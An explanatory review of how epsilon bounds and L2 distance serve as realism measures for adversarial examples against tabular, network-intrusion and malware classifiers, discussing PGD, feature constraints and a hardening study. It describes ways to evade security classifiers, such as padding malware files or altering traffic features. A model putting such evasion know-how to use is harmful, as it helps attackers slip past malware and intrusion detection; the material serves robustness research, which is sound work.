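# Epsilon bounds and L2 distance as measures of realism for adversarial examples against tabular and malware classifiers

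## What do epsilon and L2 distance measure, and what makes an adversarial example realistic?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, gives the wrong answer. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too faint for a person to notice. To keep the changes faint, researchers cap the distance between the original image and the altered one at a value called epsilon (ε). They often use L2 distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance. Researchers later applied the same rule to classifiers that work on tables, such as credit-scoring and intrusion-detection systems, and to classifiers that detect malware. The rule suits these less well because a small change, which leaves a photograph recognizable as a photograph, can make a table row describe a customer who cannot exist or produce a list of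 program features that may not match any program.

### From records and programs to lists of numbers

A tabular classifier takes a list of numbers, one per feature. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked classifiers on four security tables. Each row of the phishing table holds 48 numbers about the structure of a web address, and each row of the three network-traffic tables holds 10, 43 or 83 numbers about a connection. In the 43-number table, they replaced each word, such as the name of a network protocol, with an integer. They then standardised every column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation (the typical spread of its values), so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average.

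A program differs more from the numbers a classifier reads than a table row does. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard vocabulary. The problem space contains the real objects, such as program files, PDFs and network traffic, and the feature space contains the lists of numbers that the classifier reads. A feature mapping $\varphi$ computes the features $x$ of an object $z$, so $\varphi(z) = x$. For an Android app, $x$ might record which permissions the app requests and which system functions it calls.

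An evasion attack changes a classifier's input without changing the trained classifier. In a feature-space attack, the attacker edits the features $x$ directly, while in a problem-space attack, the attacker edits the object $z$ and φ computes the new features. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey, attributes the difficulty of problem-space attacks to φ, which is usually neither invertible nor differentiable. An attacker can therefore calculate the ideal features and still not have a program that produces them. Pierazzi and colleagues add that φ is in most cases not one-to-one, so different programs can share the same features, and that some feature vectors correspond to no program.

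For images this gap nearly closes, because the pixel values are the features. Whoever has the new numbers has the new picture.

### Measuring a change

Take a network connection with four standardised features: duration, bytes sent, bytes received and number of packets. An attack raises the duration by 0.3, lowers the bytes sent by 0.4 and leaves the other two alone, so the change is $\delta = (0.3, -0.4, 0, 0)$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the three distances in common use:

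- L0 counts the features that changed. Here it is 2.
- L2 is the square root of the summed squared changes. Here it is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest single change. Here it is 0.4.

Epsilon and L2 distance mean little unless you know how the features are scaled. Carlini and Wagner scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so turning one pixel from black to white counts as a change of 1, not 255. Columns of a table have no shared scale like this, so someone has to choose one. Rajhans and Khawarev standardise their columns, so an L∞ cap of 0.30 lets each feature move by up to 0.3 standard deviations. If every feature moves by the full 0.3, the L2 distance is about 0.95 for a row of 10 features and about 2.73 for a row of 83. When protocol names are encoded as integers, the difference between two codes depends on the order in which someone numbered the protocols,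 but it counts towards the L2 distance like any other difference.

The epsilon ball is the set of all points whose distance from the original is at most ε. It is round under L2 and a box under L∞. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example, which is a point $x'$ that the classifier gets wrong and for which $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$. Epsilon, the perturbation budget, is the maximum distance allowed. An attack may stop well short of it, so the distance reached must be measured separately.

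### Attacks with a budget, and attacks that look for the smallest change

One family of attacks fixes ε and looks inside the ball for the point where the classifier does worst. "Worst" means the highest loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from the correct one. The other family fixes the outcome, a wrong answer, and looks for the nearest point that produces it. In symbols, where $L$ is the loss, $f$ the classifier and $y$ the correct label:

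$$\max_{D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{f(x') \ne y} D(x, x').$$

Epsilon bounds and L2 distance both come from early work on image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner recount that Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples for these classifiers, searched for the closest misclassified image in L2. The later fast gradient sign method is faster but doesn't look for the closest image. It moves every pixel up or down by ε in a single step, in whichever direction raises the loss. Attacks that search for the smallest change are still in use, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) compares ensembles of them on two standard image collections under L0, L2, L∞ and L1, the sum of the absolute changes.

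Among attacks with a budget, projected gradient descent (PGD) matters most here. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) built its method around it. For an L∞ budget, PGD works as follows.

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives for each feature the direction that raises the loss.
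3. Move every feature by a small step α in its direction.
4. If any feature is now more than ε from its original value, set it back to exactly ε away. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times.

With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, a feature that the gradient pushes upward three times would end 0.3 above its starting value, so the projection reduces the increase to 0.25. For an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole change until its length is ε. Both projections enforce only the distance limit, so the resulting row may still be one that could not exist.

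Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would rarely find inputs with much higher loss. Their evidence comes from neural networks on images, and they offered the general claim as a conjecture.

Researchers usually report the outcome of an attack as either robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the classifier still labels correctly, or attack success rate, the share that it mislabels. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 papers, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) point out that the two add up to 1 if the attack starts only from inputs that the classifier had right. Otherwise the two measures can have different denominators. Suppose a classifier labels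 90 of 100 rows correctly and an attack flips 45 of those 90. The success rate among the 90 is 50%, while the robust accuracy over all 100 is 45%.

Both families of attack are related to the same quantity, the smallest change to each input that makes an attack succeed. Robust accuracy at any ε is the share of correctly labelled inputs for which this change is larger than ε. In practice nobody knows the true smallest change, because a better attack might succeed where another failed, so measured robust accuracy can be too high but not too low.

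Hardening means training or retraining a classifier on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues treat it as a problem with two layers. The inner layer finds the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the outer layer adjusts the classifier to keep that loss low. Their hardened network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, still labelled 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks. Rajhans and Khawarev tried a simpler version on tabular data, mixing single-step adversarial examples at ε = 0.05 into the training data. Accuracy averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.30 rose by roughly 0.08 to 0.12, while accuracy on unaltered rows fell by 2 to 4%. The adversarial examples used in training and testing came from the same kind of ball.

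### Why image researchers chose a norm

The epsilon ball lets researchers judge a classifier's answers on altered images without asking a person to label every image an attack produces, which nobody could do. Carlini and colleagues state the underlying assumption that a small enough change does not alter the true class. Under this assumption, if the original shows a cat, so does every image in the ball, and any other answer is a mistake. Mądry and colleagues accordingly chose their set of allowed changes to capture "perceptual similarity between images". Carlini and Wagner thought the norms were reasonable approximations of human perception, but warned that no distance matches it perfectly.

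Distance in an Lp norm, such as L2, only roughly matches how different two things look, even for images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change in any Lp norm. Images at the same L2 distance from an original can also range from nearly identical to obviously damaged.

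Gilmer and colleagues also explain how the rule became so common. Ian Goodfellow, one of their co-authors, had earlier proposed measuring the error rate within a norm ball, with Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. Gilmer and colleagues say the three meant norm-bounded examples as a "toy problem" that would be easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to harder problems. By 2018 well over fifty papers on defences had adopted more or less the same rules, many citing security as the reason, but the hoped-for transfer had not happened. The best defences in effect optimised the norm measure directly, and their protection did not seem to extend to other kinds of attack. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) still counts the toy problem as largely unsolved.

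Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real system whose attacker would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. They considered malware and rejected it. They thought it implausible that a malware author, who controls the whole file and needs it to work, would start from a randomly drawn malicious file, let alone keep the changes small in the defender's feature space.

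In 2019, Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, conceded that the norm-bounded setting is "highly limited" but defended it for two reasons. Its definition is precise enough for others to test a claim against it, and a classifier that fails inside the ball, they argued, will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. The second argument seems right for images, since an attacker who can set the pixels can produce any point in the ball. It is much weaker for tabular data and programs, where every failure that PGD finds may be at a point no attacker can reach. In that case, a low robust accuracy exaggerates the danger.

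### What "realistic" can mean

Once the ball stops guaranteeing that an example is a real input with a known label, "realistic" breaks up into several separate requirements.

The most basic requirement for realism is validity, which means that an example obeys every known rule about single features and the relations between them. Dyrmishi and colleagues, who call roughly this property "feasibility", give the example of a table in which total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit-card debt. Raising only the total by a hundredth of a standard deviation makes the row invalid, even though its distance from the original is tiny. There are also some features, such as date of birth, that an attacker cannot change at all.

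Realisability also requires that a real object with the altered features exists. A list of features can satisfy every written rule and still correspond to no working file, because the written rules are rarely complete.

The example also has to serve the attacker's purpose. Malware that evades detection but no longer does its damage is a failed attack. This requirement is harder to define for tabular data. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a loan application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed". The L0 distance is 1, but the applicant is now a worse risk and the bank would be right to refuse. They take the requirement to mean that the true label must stay the same. Kireev and colleagues, whose work they review, reject that reading. They hold that the threat is real if the attacker gets what they wanted with a feasible input, even if the correct label changes. This seems the better reading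 for fraud and credit, because attackers there want money and don't care whether the label changes.

An adversarial example is plausible if nothing about it would make a person suspicious or trigger an automated check. An income that clashes with the declared expenses breaks no hard rule, but a loan officer may still question it. How much plausibility matters depends on whether anyone reviews the inputs.

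Finally, the attack has to be worth the effort and money it takes. An example can be valid, functional and inconspicuous, and still be one that no sensible attacker would use because an easier attack exists. Gilmer and colleagues compare a carefully computed pattern on a stop sign with knocking the sign over, which takes no expertise and always works.

L2 distance is calculated from two lists of numbers and a choice of scale. The calculation leaves out the rules of the table, the program behind the features, the attacker's aim, the reviewer and the cost of each change, so distance doesn't directly measure any of these aspects of realism. It may still track one of them in a particular dataset, and Dyrmishi and colleagues cite one intrusion-detection study that argues smaller changes help preserve meaning. But researchers have to show this in each case, and most have not. Of the 53 papers in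 the review, 34 used a norm as an attack objective and 44 dealt with feasibility in some form, but only 11 considered plausibility and 6 the preservation of meaning.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) write in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that the similarity measures used for images do not transfer to tables, yet their testing tool, AURORA, still uses a distance threshold to judge plausibility. AURORA checks separately whether categorical features are valid. Its threshold is the sum of the absolute medians of the numerical features, plus 2 for each categorical feature. A numerical feature whose median is zero therefore adds nothing to the threshold, regardless of whether a change to it would look absurd or go unnoticed.

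## Why can a small change be impossible and a large one feasible?

A network flow is a row of numbers that summarises the traffic between two machines. One example has 10 connections, an average of 500 bytes per connection and 5,000 bytes in total. To put the features on a common scale, a researcher divides each by its largest value in the training data, which is 1,000 for connections, 1,500 for average bytes per connection and 1,000,000 for total bytes. In every real flow, the total equals the number of connections times the average bytes per connection.

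Suppose an attack raises only the total, from 5,000 to 5,100 bytes. The L2 distance is 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.0001, which is tiny. Yet ten connections averaging 500 bytes carry 5,000 bytes, so no traffic could produce this row. Now suppose the attacker opens ten more connections of the same size instead. The connections and the total both double, the rule still holds, and the distance is

$$\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.005^2} \approx 0.011.$$

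The possible row is more than 100 times as far from the original as the impossible one. With ε = 0.01, a researcher would accept the impossible row and reject the possible one.

| Change | Connections | Bytes per connection | Total bytes | Obeys the rule | L2 distance (maximum of 1,000 connections) | L2 distance (maximum of 100 connections) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 500 | 5,000 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
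| Raise only the total | 10 | 500 | 5,100 | No | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Send slightly more per connection | 10 | 510 | 5,100 | Yes | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| Double the connections | 20 | 500 | 10,000 | Yes | 0.011 | 0.100 |

### Rules that tie features together

A smaller epsilon doesn't solve this. The rule confines real flows to a curved surface in the three-dimensional feature space, while the epsilon ball around a flow is solid, so nearly every point in the ball lies off the surface, however small the ball is. Nothing in PGD keeps it on the surface. With an L∞ budget of 0.001, it can change the connections by 1, the bytes per connection by 1.5 and the total bytes by 1,000. If it raises all three by the maximum, the row has 11 connections, 501.5 bytes per connection and 6,000 bytes in total, but 11 × 501.5 is only 5,516.5. If the table rounds the average to a whole number, any total from about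 4,995 to 5,005 fits the original flow, but 5,100 still doesn't.

Real traffic tables contain many such rules. Rajhans and Khawarev note that packet counts constrain the bytes-per-packet ratio, and that a change which ignores this produces records no real flow could generate. None of their five attacks enforces the rule. *SoK* (2023), a survey of attacks on intrusion detection, gives an example of a slightly altered flow whose shortest gap between packets is 26 seconds and whose longest is 24. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) mentions another impossible case, an acknowledgement sent before the data packet it acknowledges has arrived.

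Features also depend on one another outside network traffic. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) describes tables that hold both a person's age and an age group, so changing one may require changing the other. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) shows a phishing page on which 100% of the links are empty, yet 20% lead to other sites. Rajhans and Khawarev regard most features of a web address as directly under a phisher's control. That seems right, but being able to control each feature separately doesn't make every combination possible.

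Some attacks compute a single change, called a universal perturbation, and add it to every row. A change that satisfies a rule like the one for flows in one row may break it in another. Adding 10 connections and 5,000 bytes keeps the example flow consistent only because its connections average 500 bytes. A flow with 10 connections averaging 300 bytes would end up with 20 connections, a listed average of still 300 bytes, and a total of 8,000 bytes instead of 6,000. According to *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026), two earlier studies of universal perturbations against intrusion detection did not consider protocol rules, valid ranges or mathematical dependencies between features.

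An attacker may be unable to produce even a row that obeys every rule. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) lists features that describe the target's replies, such as the number of packets and bytes it sends back and the time between packets. The target determines these. If the 5,000 bytes in the example were a server's replies, the attacker could double the total only by getting the server to send more.

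### The choice of scale

Suppose the busiest flow in the training data had 100 connections instead of 1,000. Ten extra connections would then count as a change of 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the distance for the doubled flow would rise from about 0.011 to about 0.1. With ε = 0.05, the doubled flow would move from inside the bound to outside it, even though the traffic and the attacker's actions are the same. The impossible row would stay at 0.0001, because its only change is to the total.

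Ben-Tov and colleagues criticise plain L2 and L∞ budgets for ignoring that one column may hold yes-or-no values and another may cover a huge range. Their attack, TabPGD, a version of PGD for tables, divides each numerical change by the range of its feature and by default allows 1/30 of that range. This sensibly stops columns with large units from dominating the distance. But the range depends on the training data, so a single unusual row can determine which attacks a researcher counts. If connections run from 0 to 1,000, the limit is 33 extra connections, enough to double a flow of 33, but if they run from 0 to 100, the limit is 3.

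L2 distance also ignores correlations between features, even after rescaling. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) explains that Euclidean (L2) distance assumes that all features have the same spread and are uncorrelated. In the example, 20 connections with a total of 10,000 bytes are as far from the original as 20 connections with a total of 0 bytes, because squaring the change removes its sign. Weighted distances are meant to account for such correlations.

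### Features that can only jump

Many columns can't change by a small amount. A binary feature is 0 or 1, so flipping it changes it by 1 on a 0–1 scale. Researchers often one-hot encode a category with several values, which gives each value its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies. Changing a flow's protocol from TCP to UDP then turns one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the L2 distance is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

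With an ordinary budget of, say, 0.3, the attacker can never flip a binary feature between 0 and 1. But PGD can move the feature from 0 to 0.3, a value it cannot have in practice. In a phishing example from Ben-Tov and colleagues, the feature records whether a page uses a "mailto" function, and an attack sets it to 0.5, although a page either uses the function or doesn't. Adding the function may take only one line of HTML, but it changes the feature by 1, which exceeds the 0.3 budget.

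Raising epsilon creates the opposite problem. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) say in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* that an attack must either severely restrict changes to categories or allow disproportionately large changes elsewhere. A budget of 1.41 is just large enough for one change of category, but it also lets a numerical feature move from one end of its range to the other, with some budget left over.

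When the columns are standardised, the distance produced by flipping a binary feature depends on how common its values are. A feature that is 1 in half the rows has a standard deviation of 0.5, so flipping it moves the example a distance of 2. If it is 1 in only 1% of rows, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the distance is about 10. Rare values aren't necessarily harder to produce, though they may well look more suspicious.

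One response is to use L0, which counts changed features instead of measuring how far they moved. Carlini and colleagues suggest that L0 may suit binary features better than L∞. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack & Adversarial Training* (2022) uses L0 as its budget for categorical data and gives the example of genetics, where a small change is a mutation in only a few nucleotides. Counting features removes the problem of scale, but the encoding still matters, because a change of category alters two one-hot columns unless they are counted as one feature. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a comparison of attacks on tabular data, reports that one-hot encoding strongly affects how many features the attacks change. Under L0, the impossible row in the flow example is still a smaller change than the doubled flow, because it changes one feature instead of two.

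### What the total leaves out

L2 distance combines the changes to all features into one number, so an easy attack and an impossible one can have the same distance. Moving one feature by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 0.3, and so does moving 100 features by 0.03 each, since $\sqrt{100 \times 0.03^2} = 0.3$. The single change might be an easy edit, or it might push a value outside its legal range. The hundred smaller changes might all follow from one small action, such as sending slightly larger packets, or they might require a hundred separate manipulations and break several rules.

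*Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* (2022) makes the best case for an L2 budget on network traffic. It argues that very large changes to a feature easily break the rules of the data or stop the attack from working, and are easier for statistical detectors to notice. It prefers L2 to L∞ because an L2 budget of 0.3 lets only one feature move by 0.3, while an L∞ budget of 0.3 lets all of them do so. The claim about large changes is plausible as a tendency, since a flow with a million connections is more likely to be impossible, or to raise an alarm, than one with eleven. But the argument shows at most that large changes are often bad. It gives no reason to think that small changes are safe, and the flow with 5,100 bytes is a counterexample.

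There is also no obvious place to set the threshold. With an image, a researcher can raise epsilon until people start to misread the picture, but *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) argues that measures designed around human perception "have no meaning" in many domains where people never perceive the inputs. An analyst who reviews flows normally sees only the altered one, so they can't compare it with the original and can only judge whether it looks odd by itself.

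Even when people read the table, a change that is smaller in L2 distance can be more noticeable. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, imagine a loan applicant who could falsify either a salary or the number of pets. A loan officer will check the salary much more carefully, so a large change to the number of pets may attract less attention than a small change to the salary. Their attack deliberately favors changes to features that an expert is less likely to check. Averaged over four credit datasets, its changes were 1.7 times as large in L2 as those of DeepFool, an attack from image research that looks for the nearest misclassified point. However, Ballet and colleagues estimated what an expert would check from each feature's correlation with the outcome, without asking any loan officers, so their experiment shows that these larger changes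 can fool the classifier but not that people overlook them.

### Large changes that leave the object working

Doubling the flow is a feasible change that a budget may rule out. Programs allow more extreme changes of this kind, because a program can contain material that doesn't affect how it runs.

Suppose a program has 100,000 bytes, and a classifier's features include the share of each of the 256 possible byte values. Zeros make up 20% of the bytes, and the rest are spread evenly over the other values. The attacker appends 100,000 zeros to the file, which the program never reads, so its behaviour doesn't change. The share of zeros rises from 20% to 60%, and every other share halves. The L2 distance over these features is about 0.40, almost all of it from the zeros, and more padding moves it towards 0.80.

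Erdemir and colleagues observed this kind of effect with real attacks on Windows malware. The attacks added bytes to a file without changing its core function. Out of 2,381 features, they affected only three groups: the byte histogram, a second histogram of how random the bytes are, and information about the file's sections. An attacker can change the features in those groups a lot with little effort, but may not be able to change others at all. In Android malware, for instance, a malicious function may need permission to read the phone's location, so the attacker can't remove that permission, even though removing it would change only one binary feature.

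A perturbation budget that treats all features alike allows too little change to padding and too much to the features that the program needs.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, put both errors into one framework. They were writing about images and asked whether a small distance captures perceptual similarity, meaning that two images look alike to a person. In symbols, $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$ is a necessary condition if

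$$x' \text{ looks like } x \;\Rightarrow\; D(x, x') \le \epsilon,$$

and a sufficient condition if

$$D(x, x') \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; x' \text{ looks like } x.$$

Rotated and shifted images can still look like the originals without being close to them in L2 distance. Sharif and colleagues give two examples that are at least 15.83 from the originals, where the maximum possible distance is 55.43.

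To test whether a small distance is sufficient for an altered image to look the same to people, researchers recruited 399 people online and asked them to label images. One group saw unaltered images, another saw adversarial images meant to look unchanged, and a third saw images within a similar distance meant to mislead people as well as the classifier. The L2 test used small colour photographs and a fixed distance of 6. People correctly labelled 93% of the unaltered images and 89% of the ordinary adversarial ones, but only 57% of those designed to mislead them. The L0 test used handwritten digits, some of which a member of the team edited by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels on average. People labelled 3% of the edited digits correctly, compared with 95% of the originals.

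These results show that the distance limit alone doesn't prevent adversarial images from looking wrong. A lower limit might, but it might also exclude many of the attacks that researchers want to study. As Sharif and colleagues say, the results don't show that published adversarial images look wrong. The experiments covered two image collections and two classifiers.

For tables and programs, the two questions are whether closeness to $x$ is sufficient, and whether it is necessary, for an example to be one that could exist and serve the attacker. It isn't sufficient, as the flow with 5,100 bytes shows, and it isn't necessary, as the doubled flow and the padded program show. The product rule is enough to reject the 5,100-byte flow, and running the padded program can show whether it still works, so no user study is needed.

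Ballet and colleagues view Lp norms more favourably, arguing that their known flaws apply less to tables because nobody can manipulate a table in the ways that cause trouble for images. Rotating a row of numbers does make no sense, but doubling a flow seems closely equivalent to shifting an image, since one simple action changes several numbers at once and leaves the object intact.

Sharif and colleagues also warn that combining flawed conditions may not fix their flaws. If a researcher requires a row to be close to the original and to satisfy every rule, the rules remove the impossible rows, but the distance limit still excludes distant rows that are feasible. Whether that matters depends on whether the attacker has any reason to stay close.

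### Does failure inside the ball still imply danger?

Carlini and colleagues defend the epsilon ball on the grounds that a classifier that fails inside it will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic threats too. If they are right, the ball is a useful test even when its examples are unrealistic, though they accept that a classifier that passes may still fail against a realistic attacker.

Let $B$ be the set of points in the ball around an input, and $R$ the set of points that a real attacker could produce from it. If $B$ lies entirely inside $R$, as it roughly does for images, any failure in $B$ is also a failure in $R$, and the argument holds. For the flow, most of $B$ lies outside $R$, and the doubled flow can lie in $R$ but outside $B$. A failure in one set then doesn't imply a failure in the other, and robust accuracy measured on $B$ could be higher or lower than it would be against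 the real attacker.

In an extreme case, a classifier could label every flow correctly when the total is within 1% of the product of the other two features, and label everything else harmless. An attack with ε = 0.02 can break the product rule by more than 1% for any malicious flow, so robust accuracy on malicious flows is 0%. Yet no attacker who sends real traffic can fool this classifier, because every adversarial example in the ball is invalid.

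No one would build such a classifier on purpose, and "almost certainly" is a claim about classifiers that people do build. The evidence on those partly supports Carlini and colleagues. Sheatsley and colleagues tested whether rules between features protect intrusion-detection classifiers. They learned the rules from two traffic datasets and limited their attacks to changes that obeyed them. The attacks still succeeded more than 95% of the time. When the attacker controlled only five randomly chosen features, about half still succeeded. So a classifier can remain easy to fool even when attacks must obey such rules.

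The rules in that experiment were fairly weak, though. Under each rule, if a flow has a certain property, such as using TCP, every other feature must take a value from its own permitted set. This can prevent a UDP flow from having TCP flags, but it can't require one number to be the product of two others, so the flow with 5,100 bytes could pass. The attacks also changed features rather than actual traffic, so the 95% success rate applies to rows that obey the learned rules, which may include rows that no attacker can produce.

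Other results are less consistent. Ben-Tov and colleagues report that a different study by Sheatsley and colleagues, which used a richer kind of learned rule, found attack success rates of at most 60% and concluded that such rules make classifiers more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% with the same kind of rule and their own attack, which suggests that some of the apparent protection came from a weak attack. The disagreement also means that a classifier's failure within the epsilon ball doesn't show how often a realistic attack will succeed, even where it correctly predicts that some will. Measuring that rate requires checking which of the examples are valid, which researchers have begun to do for PGD.

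The defence of epsilon bounds is harder to make for malware, which Carlini and colleagues themselves treat as an exception. They say that keeping the change small may not matter there, since the attacker needs a program that keeps its malicious behaviour and evades detection. The attacker also usually can't set the features directly. A malware classifier that fails inside an epsilon ball may well be easy to evade, but finding out requires modifying a program and running it.

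## Does training on norm-bounded examples protect against real attacks?

Even if most points in an epsilon ball match no real object, they might still be useful for training. A classifier that learns to handle impossible inputs may learn to handle possible ones too, and impossible inputs are quick to make. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) timed several attacks in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. PGD needed 0.002 seconds on average to alter the features of one malicious program, while an attack that edits the program itself needed 45.3 seconds. At those speeds, 10,000 examples take 20 seconds with PGD and more than five days with the other attack.

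The study, whose first author later led the review of 53 papers on tabular attacks, tested whether models can be hardened with norm-bounded examples instead of realistic ones, which are harder to generate. The answer was different for Windows malware, botnet traffic and text. The study's explanation of these differences is weaker than its results.

### A null result on Windows malware

For the malware case, Dyrmishi and colleagues used 17,584 Windows program files, half of them malicious. Half of the harmless files use packing, which hides a program's code until it runs. Without harmless packed files in the training data, a classifier may treat packing itself as a sign of malware. The researchers described each file with 24,222 features, including header values, imported libraries and functions, and the frequency of each byte value. Their classifier was a random forest, in which 100 decision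 trees vote on whether a file is malicious.

PGD needs a gradient, and a random forest has no useful one because its output stays constant over small regions and then jumps. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on the same data and ran PGD on that. Both models had an AUC of 0.91. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

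Four attacks supplied examples for hardening:

- PGD changed the features with only a distance limit.
- MoEvA2 is a genetic search, which repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps the best. It looked for altered features that also obey written rules.
- An unconstrained version of MoEvA2 ran the same search without the rules.
- AIMED searched over altered program files and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated machine, to test whether they still worked.

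The researchers checked all the examples against rules for the features, such as that a program can't import more individual functions than its stated total. None of the PGD examples obeyed the rules, and only 2% of those from unconstrained MoEvA2 did. All the examples from MoEvA2 and AIMED passed. But MoEvA2 produces only lists of features, so even its valid examples may not match any working program.

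Each attack started from the same 1,500 malicious files. The researchers added the altered versions to the training data, retrained the forest and then attacked it with AIMED. They attacked only malware that the forest already detected, which was 1,069 test files for the original forest.

| Examples used for hardening | Examples that obey the rules | Accuracy on unaltered files | Robust accuracy against AIMED |
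|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| Unconstrained MoEvA2 | 2% | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.20% | 95.24% |

AIMED got about 24% of the malware past the original forest. Hardening on AIMED's own examples cut this to about 5%, while hardening on PGD examples left it at 23%, an improvement of 0.58 percentage points, or about six of the 1,069 files. Hardening on either version of MoEvA2 made the forest slightly worse. If the only problem with PGD had been that its examples broke the rules, the rule-abiding version of MoEvA2 should have helped.

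Dyrmishi and colleagues also increased the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 for PGD and both versions of MoEvA2, but robust accuracy stayed flat. They concluded that if a small number of unrealistic examples doesn't help, a larger number won't either, whatever the computing budget. That is a strong claim to base on a fourfold increase, but nothing in the malware results suggests that more examples would have worked.

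### How far the examples moved

To explain the result, the researchers compared how far each attack had moved its inputs. Raw L2 distances aren't comparable between datasets with different features, so they introduced a ratio that they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, x')}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

Here $x$ is the original, $x'$ is its adversarial version, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest correctly classified input of the target class. For malware, $x^{nn}$ is the nearest harmless program that the classifier correctly classifies as harmless. An aggressiveness of 0.5 means the attack moved the malware by half its original distance to that program, though not necessarily towards it.

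The mean aggressiveness was 0.02 for PGD and 42.26 for AIMED. On average, a PGD example had covered a fiftieth of the distance to the nearest harmless program. It was nearly a copy of a malicious file, with the same label, which may be enough to explain why the forest learned so little from it. A larger epsilon would not have changed this, because the distance PGD reached stopped growing at ε = 0.1.

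AIMED's average aggressiveness of 42.26 needs more caution because the reported standard deviations look misplaced. The study lists 629.34 for MoEvA2, whose mean is 0.02, and 0 for AIMED. Aggressiveness can't be negative, and 1,500 non-negative numbers with a mean of 0.02 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.8. The 629.34 probably belongs to AIMED, in which case its mean is a poor guide to a typical file. Seven files with an aggressiveness of about 9,000 and 1,493 files close to zero would give roughly the same mean and standard deviation. AIMED's largest L2 changes were well above PGD's, so some of its files clearly moved much farther, but a median would better describe the rest.

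The researchers also compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. PGD and both versions of MoEvA2 each had an average similarity to AIMED of 0.39, which corresponds to an angle of about 67 degrees.

The three values are surprisingly close, given that the attacks changed very different features. PGD changed nearly all of them, while both versions of MoEvA2 changed only those for byte frequencies. AIMED changed 266 features in every file, most of them describing imported functions. The researchers may have compared the altered inputs rather than the changes. Because PGD and MoEvA2 barely moved their inputs, each comparison would then effectively be between the original file and AIMED's version, and all three would give the same number. The study's description of the measure fits either reading. If they compared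 the inputs, 0.39 does not measure the direction of the changes.

### Botnet traffic, where PGD was enough

The same procedure gave the opposite result for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The researchers trained a neural network on traffic features, separately for each of three botnets (Neris, Rbot and Virut). They replaced AIMED with FENCE, an attack that changes related features together so that the rules between them still hold. PGD and FENCE each had an L2 budget of 12, which is enough to move one feature by 12 standard deviations because the features were standardised.

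None of PGD's examples obeyed the traffic rules, and all of FENCE's did. Even so, training on PGD examples raised robust accuracy against FENCE from 0% to 100% on Neris, from 70.84% to 100% on Virut and from 84.85% to 100% on Rbot. Training on FENCE's own examples gave the same three scores. (The study's prose gives slightly lower figures than its table, including a gain of 96 points for PGD, but they lead to the same conclusion.)

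Training on PGD examples also reduced performance on unaltered traffic less than training on FENCE examples did. On Virut, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.79 with PGD and to 0.72 with FENCE. The Rbot results deserve less weight because that classifier detected the botnet poorly even before hardening, with an AUC of only 0.64.

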